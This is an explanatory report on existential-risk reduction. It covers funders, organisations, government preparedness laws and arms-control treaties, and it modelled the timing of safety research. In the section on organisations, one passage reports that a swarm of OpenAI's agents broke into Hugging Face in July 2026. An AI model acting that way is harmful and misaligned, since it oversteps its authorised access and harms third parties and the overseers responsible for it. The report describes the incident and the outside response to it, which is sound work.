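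In the model, safety knowledge reduces all later danger, so it is worth more the earlier it is gained. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.39. Knowledge that halved the hazard from the start would cut the risk to 50%. The same knowledge gained after half the original hazard had passed would cut it only to about 65%.

Gan lets the company take computing power from customers, provided they lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. If the company devotes a constant 14.8% to safety, the risk falls from 75% to 57.7%. If it starts with more than a third in safety and then reduces the share in steps, the risk falls to 51%. Most of the improvement comes from doing more safety research, and doing it early adds 6.7 percentage points. When the initial risk is 25%, the early schedule cuts it to 14%.

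These results assume that half of what the company learns about safety at the starting allocation needs no dedicated computing power, that what it learns remains useful for stronger systems, and that the danger ends after the 18 months. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match another judgement from the AI Futures Project, that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the 75% risk to 40%. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), he notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

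Nearsightedness could also change the answer. If safety research becomes more productive as AI systems grow more capable, shifting effort later can be better in the model, but only if productivity rises more than about 3.2-fold over the period. Ord guessed in 2014 that specific research might be worth ten times as much later, which would exceed that threshold, but he was comparing decades, and the company in the model has 18 months.

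## Who pays for the work, and which organisations carry it out?

Most of the private money for reducing existential risk comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology. Their announcements are easy to misread, because a donor may be free to withdraw a pledge, and a grant goes to a named recipient who may take several years to spend it.

The figures below for Coefficient Giving come mainly from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and those for the Hewlett Foundation come from one of its announcements (2026). The OpenAI figures are from WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Liron Shapira, who helps choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives the size of its 2026 round.

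| Funder | Pledged or planned | Granted | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, all funds | | Over $1 billion in 2025; over $8 billion since 2014 | Global health, farm animals, AI, biosecurity |
| Coefficient's cross-cutting fund for catastrophic risks | | Over $400 million in total | Research, training and careers |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion with no deadline (October 2025); at least $1 billion within a year (March 2026) | $7.6 million in 2024; $40.5 million to community groups in 2025 | Health, jobs, "AI resilience" |
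| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million (2026 round) | | Mainly extinction risk from AI |
| Hewlett Foundation | $100 million over five years (July 2026); another $10 million during 2026 | $10 million (February 2026) | Security risks from new technology |

Only part of the billion dollars from Coefficient Giving went to work on catastrophic risks. According to Coefficient's updates, its largest grant, $276 million given jointly with the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2026, will buy mosquito nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The cross-cutting fund has made more than 250 grants, but its total excludes grants from Coefficient's separate funds for AI and biosecurity.

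Coefficient still depends on one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million of the 2025 total, so roughly four-fifths came from the couple. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple have given over $4 billion, about half of what Coefficient has directed since 2014. Other donors' money explains some of the gap. The Forbes figure is also about a year older, and it may exclude grants that Coefficient had approved but the couple had not yet paid. The couple have about $21 billion left.

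The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger funder. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, so giving away $1 billion a year would use less than 1% of its wealth. Much of the money will go to medical research and to AI's effects on jobs and children. "AI resilience", the programme closest to existential risk, covers the safety of AI models and preparation for biological threats, but also making AI tools safer for young people. In 2024 the foundation gave $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since closed and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable AI. Together these made up about a quarter of the money it granted that year.

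Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His first priority is to keep AI from causing human extinction. He supports restrictions, such as speed limits on training or a global off switch, as well as attempts to make AI safe if it arrives anyway. About 40 people can each award small early grants from budgets of around $250,000, so in 2026 some applicants could expect an answer within two weeks of the deadline. Smaller funds mostly support individual researchers and new projects. One of these, the Long-Term Future Fund, takes donations from the public.

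Hewlett is an older foundation with no roots in effective altruism. Its initiative covers the threats AI poses to power grids, water systems and hospitals, and risks from biotechnology and quantum computing. Much of that work may concern disasters well short of extinction, though some of the same defences would help against worse ones.

### Anthropic's listing

On 19 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in the largest stock-market launch on record. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes how some of this wealth might reach charity. The table values each source at the offer price. The two staff rows are scaled down from estimates by the news site TechCrunch, which were based on a share price of $95.

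| Source | Value at $83 a share | How firm is it? | When could it be available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $70 billion | Anthropic has already contributed the shares | No timetable |
| Shares that staff have pledged | $20 billion | Depends on staff carrying out their pledges | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | Depends on the staff gifts | As staff give |
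| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | "Voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding | Some around May 2027, the rest by about November 2027 |

The total is about $248 billion, but it changes with the share price. In October the founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private valuation (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The shares fell 21%, from $111.50 at the open on their first day to $87.64 at the close two trading days later.

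Anthropic staff cannot sell all their shares at once. Under the rules described in Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, an employee with 100,000 shares could sell 10,000 on the first day and another 35,000 after the first quarterly results, early in 2027. To sell the other 55,000, the employee must commit in advance to the number, price and date, and many staff must then wait 60 days. Some will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so charities may receive nothing until years after the gift is complete for tax purposes.

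Large holders can also lower the share price by selling. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* notes that only about 6% of the company trades freely. The Public Benefit Fund holds 847 million shares, while the company and its existing shareholders sold only 980 million to the public. If the fund sold quickly, it would probably push the price down and get less for its remaining shares.

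Most of Anthropic's named gifts so far are for purposes other than reducing existential risk. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million to a fellowship that places people early in their careers at non-profits, and $50 million to Bay Area charities. The first recipients of the Bay Area money included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. The gift most closely related to existential risk is $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

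Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Olson (2026) adds in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company means to keep much of its AI safety research in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving, perhaps including direct payments to particular groups of people. The founders have not decided who will receive their money.

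Staff gifts may therefore matter most for reducing existential risk. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch interviews which suggest that much of this money will go to AI safety and to groups connected with effective altruism. If 1% of the $136 billion from the fund, the staff and the matching gifts went to reducing existential risk, that would be nearly $1.4 billion. Hazell estimates that grantmakers now direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety.

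Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV, that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects people who made their money from AI to feel more urgency, because they see great danger and promise in the technology.

### What each hazard receives

Private donors probably give tens of millions of dollars a year to work on nuclear policy, something like a tenth of what they give to AI safety. If they divided their money in proportion to risk, nuclear work would get about a hundredth as much as AI safety on Ord's estimates, and about a fifth as much on the superforecasters'. But these private sums leave out governments, which spend far more on nuclear security than foundations do.

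The nuclear field also lost one of its largest private funders. The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work, and made its last grants by 2023. It had set out to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, but an evaluation it commissioned found no clear route to that goal. The decision may have been reasonable given the foundation's own strategy, but it left think tanks and university programmes competing for much less money. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has since opened a fund for nuclear policy.

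Biosecurity has a broader mix of public and private funders. The British government has committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI and Anthropic will each add £100 million in credits for using their models. The credits cannot pay for other expenses, such as virologists' salaries, and probably cost the companies much less than their face value. It would therefore be misleading to say the lab has £300 million to spend.

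Private donors play only a small part in asteroid defence, because a space telescope costs more than most of them can afford. The B612 Foundation, a charity that former astronauts helped to found, planned a privately funded asteroid-hunting telescope called Sentinel at a cost of about $450 million. It failed to raise the money and gave up the project. NASA now spends a few hundred million dollars a year on planetary defence and is building its own asteroid-hunting telescope.

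Work on feeding people after a nuclear winter gets very little funding. The best-known organisation devoted to it, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), appealed in 2025 for $800,000 to avoid cutting half of its programmes. That is about 0.3% of Coefficient and GiveWell's grant for mosquito nets. The comparison shows that a relatively small sum would change the size of this field, though it does not prove that ALLFED deserved the money more.

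### Counting the whole field

Critics have tried to add up what donors spend on existential risk from AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured, citing Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. Fortune (2025) reported that she had documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt, and had traced much of their funding to Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count, these donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce the danger.

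A total like this covers many years. Spread over a decade, it would average about $100 million a year, much less than the present rate. It could also change by up to $400 million depending on whether it includes Coefficient's cross-cutting fund, which supports some people who go on to work on pandemics. Bankman-Fried's promises are also hard to count, because FTX collapsed before his charity had paid all of them.

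A later report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives much larger sums. It claims that a network of donors centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, calls the *New York Post*'s article about the report deceptive. That article says $611 million went to political candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. If this sum is part of the $5.9 billion, about nine-tenths of the money went elsewhere, most likely to Coefficient's health grants.

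Weiss-Blatt's point that funding is concentrated is stronger than either total. One couple supplies most of the money Coefficient directs, and no other private funder in the table has yet given on a similar scale.

### The organisations

These funders pay for several kinds of organisation. University centres study the risks and train students. Policy institutes draft rules and try to persuade governments to adopt them. Technical non-profits develop safeguards or test whether existing ones work. Field-building organisations recruit and train people for the other three.

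| Kind | Organisation | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| University centre | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Closed in April 2024 |
| University centre | Global Priorities Institute, Oxford, which studied how to do the most good | Closed in 2025 |
| University centre | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Open; founded in 2012 |
| Policy institute | Nuclear Threat Initiative | Active on nuclear and biological security |
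| Policy institute | Institute for Progress (IFP) | Active; published its DNA strategy in 2026 |
| Policy institute | Centre for the Governance of AI | Active; began inside the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Technical non-profit | Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI | Active |
| Technical non-profit | SecureBio, which works on detecting new pathogens | Active |
| Field-builder | 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice | Active |
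| Field-builder | MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors | Active |

Some organisations move from one kind of work to another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent most of its history on the mathematics of safe AI, then largely gave that up to campaign for a halt to AI development.

Redwood is a good example of what a donor can get from a technical non-profit. Coefficient helped start it and still funds it (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Redwood was one of two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in. Its researchers already had the relevant skills because donors had funded their work years earlier, before anyone could know which incident it would help with. Funding from outside the company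 also makes it easier for such a group to publish findings that the company dislikes.

Field-building is cheap by comparison. In 2026 Coefficient awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations that help people move into careers where they could do more good, an average of less than $500,000 each. It had planned to spend far less but received more good applications than it expected.

People also move between funders and the groups that seek their money. Caleb Watney co-founded IFP and now oversees Coefficient's public policy work, including its grants on American AI policy. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to run the OpenAI Foundation's health programme. Such experience helps a funder judge proposals, but it can make the field's judgements less independent.

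### When a funder or a host institution fails

Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation distinguished targeted from broad work, ran it. By September the fund had committed about $160 million, at least four times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. In November FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund's whole team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

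Organisations that had hired people on the strength of a promised grant had no way to pay them. Lawyers recovering money for FTX's customers and other creditors could also try to take back grants that organisations had already received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return nearly $27 million. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was the only other funder large enough to fill much of the gap. It invited applications from groups that had lost money, but temporarily paused most new commitments to longtermist work while it decided how selective to become. As a result, even groups that had never taken money from FTX could find it harder to get a grant.

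The Future of Humanity Institute had willing donors, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy promised it up to £13.3 million. But it belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, which, by the institute's own account, stopped it from hiring or raising money from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, nineteen years after Bostrom founded it.

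A university gives a research group students, colleagues and a respected name, but it also controls the group's contracts. The Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford to become an independent non-profit in 2021, so it survived the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute. A second donor would not have saved the institute, because the threat came from its faculty. Independence would not have protected the Centre from losing a major donor.

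Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. This is difficult because several of the funders own shares in the same company, Anthropic. Tallinn is one of its largest shareholders, according to Shapira. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025, and it was worth an estimated $500 million later that year. If an organisation has grants from Coefficient, Tallinn and ten Anthropic employees, a crash in Anthropic's shares could reduce all twelve sources of income in the same month. Coefficient's funding would probably fall least, since most of Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook.

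## What do national governments do?

Private donors can pay for research and respirators, but only governments can make companies follow rules or prepare a whole country for disaster. Most governments plan for particular emergencies and have no policy on existential risk as such. The United States has a law on it, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, though much of what it requires may never have happened.

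### The American law

The Act gives its duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The table lists these duties as they appear in the U.S. Code and its notes.

| Duty | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks with sixteen sets of senior officials and report to four committees of Congress | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | RAND published an assessment for the department in 2024 |
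| Add a strategy for protecting civilians to each federal interagency disaster plan | None | No public record |
| Test the strategy in a national exercise | One year after adding the strategy | No public record |
| Recommend further preparations and powers to Congress | None | No public record |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise | No public record |

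The strategy has to cover people's basic needs when power, water, transport and hospitals have failed. It has no deadline, and the exercise and the last report come due only after the strategy is written.

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as introduced in June 2022, was stronger than the final law. It would have made the President responsible, with help from a new interagency committee, and required the strategy within a year. It would also have required a review of whether the government itself could keep working through a global catastrophe. The final law includes none of these provisions. It gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the work and provides no money for it.

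### RAND's assessment

Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on six hazards and asked the same questions about each, such as how a disaster would unfold, what could be done about it and how good the evidence is. They considered deaths as well as damage to ecosystems, economies, governments and people's basic capabilities, so a disaster that killed few people could still count as catastrophic. The Department of Homeland Security paid for the work but does not necessarily endorse it.

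| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, but by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | About 3 km across: one every 10 million years | Craters and telescope surveys | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
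| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption every 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, poor on when and where | Constant |

Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. It let the department omit figures for individual threats if they were not "reasonably feasible and credible", but not the total. Willis and colleagues gave no total because they would have had little confidence in such a number from any source. Leaving it out is defensible, but it makes the assessment hard to use for setting a budget. Four of the six risks are increasing, and an official cannot tell from the table which of them should get more money.

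Even for the better-understood hazards, estimates of frequency are uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about every 6 million years, which is hard to reconcile with RAND's longer interval for smaller asteroids. The estimate of one supereruption every 15,000 years also depends on a large correction for missing evidence. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, mostly from the past 50 million years, or roughly one every million years. If that estimate is right, they have found only about one in seventy.

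RAND's list of possible countermeasures shows a problem with the strategy that Congress ordered. A plan for looking after survivors could be useful after a supervolcano erupts but of little use against AI. RAND lists no credible way to prevent an eruption, but governments could warn people, evacuate them and supply food afterwards. For AI, it lists several ways to prevent harm, including a pause in development, but none to recover from a catastrophe, because nobody knows what form one would take.

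The ten-year reporting cycle has a similar weakness. The next report is due in December 2033, which is far too late for AI, though soon enough for volcanoes.

### What happened to the later duties

There appears to be no public record that the government has written the strategy or held the exercise. It may have done some of this work without publishing it, but both agencies have had other things to deal with, and FEMA's future has been in doubt since January 2025.

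That month President Trump set up a council to review FEMA. According to the Congressional Research Service, he dismissed all the members of FEMA's existing advisory council at about the same time. News reports described a dispute over a proposal to halve the agency's staff. The review council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. The report recommends a smaller workforce with more staff outside Washington, a higher threshold for federal help with rebuilding, and lump-sum grants to states, introduced over two to three years. None of the recommendations in the Congressional Research Service's summary concerns the 2022 Act.

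The consultancy KPMG says that under the overall plan, state and local governments would lead and FEMA would concentrate on standards, coordination and catastrophes. This could free FEMA to prepare for the worst disasters. But the Act requires planners to assume that state and local governments are largely unable to function and that the armed forces can give little help. A state-led system would be weakest in that situation. The Congressional Research Service also asks, in *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, whether FEMA will keep the capacity to coordinate the federal response to major incidents.

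Congress may change FEMA further. The *FEMA Act of 2025* (2025), from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, would take it out of the Department of Homeland Security and make it independent. The agency's stated mission would include catastrophic incidents, which is encouraging, but the two officials who share the duties of the 2022 Act would then work for separate organisations. The committee approved the bill in September 2025, but by May 2026 no senator had introduced a matching one. Reorganisation has already affected the list of officials whom the Secretary must consult, because it includes the head of the United States Agency for International Development, which the administration closed in 2025.

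### How a national risk register works

The United Kingdom has a more established system. It has published a national risk register since 2008, based on a longer classified assessment. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely variations. They then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and plot it on a grid. They assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks. In the 2023 register's pandemic scenario, half the population is infected and up to 840,000 people die. The register gives this scenario the highest impact score and a 5–25% chance of happening within five years.

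This is useful for deciding how many hospital beds or body bags to have ready, but it works badly for rare extremes such as a supereruption. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%, and the highest impact score everything above 1,000 deaths. On RAND's figure, the chance of a supereruption in any five years is about 0.03%. If, purely for illustration, the resulting famine would kill 30 million people in Britain, the expected toll is about 10,000 deaths. An industrial accident with a 0.1% chance of killing 2,000 people has an expected toll of two deaths, yet both risks would get the same likelihood and impact scores.

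The volcanic scenario in the register is an eruption in Iceland that affects Britain. A supereruption is not on the grid, presumably because it counts as a highly unlikely variation. This is sensible for planning, since an Icelandic eruption is far more likely, but it means no department is responsible for thinking about a supereruption.

Using a single scenario can also mislead planners about more ordinary dangers. Before Covid-19, Britain prepared mainly for influenza. In its 2017 risk register, the government suggested that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 in Britain.

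In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning criticised the UK's risk assessment system as too secretive and too focused on the short term. The assessment then looked only a year or two ahead. The committee also thought officials gave too much weight to how likely a disaster was and too little to how much damage it would do. It wanted the government to build up general resilience, which would help whatever happened, and to appoint a chief risk officer to run a new preparedness office.

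The government did not create that post, but appointed a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office. It lengthened the period for assessing accidents and natural hazards to five years, published much more of the classified assessment and promised Parliament an annual statement on resilience. In 2025 it published a separate analysis of chronic risks, which are long-term problems that do not fit the grid, and included AI among them. These are improvements, but five years is still a short time for judging a danger that occurs once in thousands of years. The official inquiry into Covid-19 recommended in 2024 that planners consider a range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on one, though the range would need to include extreme scenarios to help with extreme risks.

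### Shelters, briefings and supplies for three days

Switzerland also ranks its risks, but it relies more than most countries on physical protection. Since the 1960s it has required shelter space for its population, and it now has about nine million places, roughly one for every resident. It also makes importers hold several months' reserves of staple foods. The shelters and reserves can help even if nobody predicts which war or accident will happen. However, they were designed for the Cold War, and the food would run out before a nuclear winter ended.

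New Zealand passed a law in 2020 to make officials think further ahead. It requires the head of each government department to publish a briefing on long-term trends, risks and opportunities at least once every three years, independently of ministers. This gives civil servants a reason to raise subjects that no minister has asked about. But the law does not require anyone to act on the briefings, and departments choose their own topics, so every department could leave out the worst risks. Bodies such as the Welsh commissioner for future generations have a similar weakness.

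The European Union's preparedness strategy of March 2025 tries to involve everyone, from governments and armed forces to companies and households. It has 30 main actions, including a joint assessment of risks, coordinated stockpiles and advice that households should be able to look after themselves for at least 72 hours. Three days of water and tinned food would help in a flood or a power cut and reduce the pressure on emergency services. In a global catastrophe, these supplies would mostly give governments three days to arrange other help. Member states keep the main responsibility for civil protection, so the strategy depends on what each of them does.

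### AI institutes and AI laws

Governments have also begun to build their own expertise on advanced AI. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed the center up to $10 million in 2024. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea have similar bodies.

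The British and American AI safety institutes began without legal power to inspect a model, so they depended on companies to give them access. Voluntary access can produce good research, because companies share more with people they trust, but a company with something to hide could refuse.

Laws can require more. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, so developers should be filing reports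 long before anything threatens humanity.

California's law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a company worth over a trillion dollars. A company could also comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. California is relying mainly on publicity and on employees, whom the law protects if they report a serious danger.

The European Union's rules go further. Since August 2025, they have required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. South Korea's AI law, which includes safety duties for very large models, took effect in January 2026, and New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027. The American state laws may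 not last, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Why some of this work lapses

Programmes tend to last longer if a particular official is responsible for them, they have their own budget, and someone must report on them by a fixed date. NASA has a planetary defence office with its own funding, and a 2005 law gave the agency a target of finding 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA missed the target, but Congress could see by how much, and this helped make the case for the asteroid-hunting telescope that NASA is now building.

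A law does not guarantee that a programme survives. In the same month as the 2022 Act, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration had left it without staff. Naming one department is not enough either. Britain assigns each risk to a lead department, but a severe pandemic also closes schools and businesses, and the Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the Cabinet Office should lead preparations for emergencies on that scale.

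The 2022 Act names the officials responsible and requires reports, but it has no budget and sets no deadline for its most practical requirement, a civilian-protection strategy. Congress could add a deadline with a short amendment, which would also put the exercise and the report that follow the strategy on a schedule.

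## What can governments only do together?

A country can stockpile food and screen its own DNA orders, but its laws cannot stop another country from hiding an outbreak or building a weapon. Preventing those dangers requires international agreements, and some kinds of agreement are much easier to reach than others. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the result.

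| Kind of good | What decides the result | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The country that does most | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable country may act alone |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's efforts added together | Cutting emissions | Each country leaves too much to the others |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Containing a pathogen | Countries take part if they expect all the rest to, and richer ones have reason to help poorer ones |
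| Mutual restraint | Whether anyone does the forbidden thing | Not building or using a weapon | Agreements last if countries can detect cheating and respond to it |

Barrett adds a fifth kind, coordination on shared standards such as international time. These agreements need little enforcement, because a country that ignores the standard mostly harms itself.

Weakest-link and aggregate goods give countries different incentives to contribute. Suppose ten countries can eradicate a disease, a weakest-link good, only if each spends $1 billion, and success is worth $3 billion to each. If nine are sure to pay, the tenth gains $2 billion by paying too. Cutting emissions is an aggregate good and runs into the usual public-good problem. If each country's $1 billion brought $3 billion of benefits spread evenly over all ten, each would get back only $300 million from its own spending, so it would do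 better by not paying, whatever the others did.

Mutual restraint has the same problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by cheating, but if both cheat, both are worse off than if neither had. Barrett (1999) notes that without a central authority, cooperation fails if the game is played only once. But governments deal with each other for decades, so fear of retaliation can deter them from cheating, provided they can see what the others are doing.

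Even a task that one country can do alone can cause disputes. If a country deflected an asteroid too little, the impact might move from one country to another. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet is a harder case, since one state could do it cheaply and every other state would have to live with the result. The Global Priorities Project warns that regions would disagree about how much cooling they wanted, and that some might try to reverse it. It recommends international rules for research on the subject, which would require restraint from countries that could act alone.

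### Nuclear weapons

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) describes how the treaty weakened before it expired. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both governments said they were still keeping to the limits. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty ended, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (August 2026) reported that the two countries had spent six months without any arms control.

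The American objection was mainly about China. *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, calling a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". China has more than 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia have about 4,000 each, and China refuses to join talks while it is so far behind. Russia says that if China is included, Britain and France should be too.

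It is harder for three countries to agree to limit their arsenals than for two. Suppose each of the three wanted as many warheads as the other two combined. If Russia had 1,550 and China 600, the United States would want 2,150. Russia would then want 2,750, and the numbers would keep rising. All three could be satisfied only if none of them had any warheads. No government has made exactly this demand, but American officials who worry about facing Russia and China together reason similarly.

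New START is a partial exception to the rule that restraint lasts if countries can detect cheating. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections under the treaty before the pandemic, and satellites can still count missile silos. The treaty lapsed anyway, because relations collapsed over Ukraine and the American government no longer thought a limit covering only the two countries was in its interest.

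Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, adds that they chose no format for negotiations and did not commit to a new treaty. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had used the same words in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

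On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military talks that had stopped in 2021. This smaller agreement may do more to prevent a mistaken launch. The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force. It forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check the other members' civilian nuclear material.

### Biological weapons

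Nearly every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A support unit of about four people in Geneva organises meetings and collects the yearly declarations that members are supposed to send, though many never do. Ord points out in his book that the convention's budget is smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The equivalent body for chemical weapons has about 500 staff, and its inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

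The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so its members have to trust each other to comply. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

Negotiators worked on a system of inspections from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating and expose companies' secrets. The first objection has some merit, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a dangerous quantity of a pathogen is far easier to hide than a missile. In 2022 members set up a working group, which has discussed verification again. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United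 States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave no details of how it would work.

If members paid to double the support unit to eight people, it could follow up on missing declarations and help poorer countries write laws, but it would still have no right to enter a laboratory.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not yet in force. Countries postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explains that they cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. The older International Health Regulations already apply, and they require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within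 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute over what each side gets in return. Despite the headline, nobody has signed the agreement. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to have new genetic data at once, as they did in January 2020, when Chinese researchers published the coronavirus genome and vaccine work could begin. Many poorer countries remember that they shared the danger of Covid-19 but waited far longer for vaccines. Some want to keep the data in a database open only to users who sign a contract with WHO.

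The main agreement already sets a target for what manufacturers should give back. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to offer WHO 20% of its production, at least half of that as a donation, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a hostile account from a partisan Canadian outlet. The annex has to define which manufacturers count as participating.

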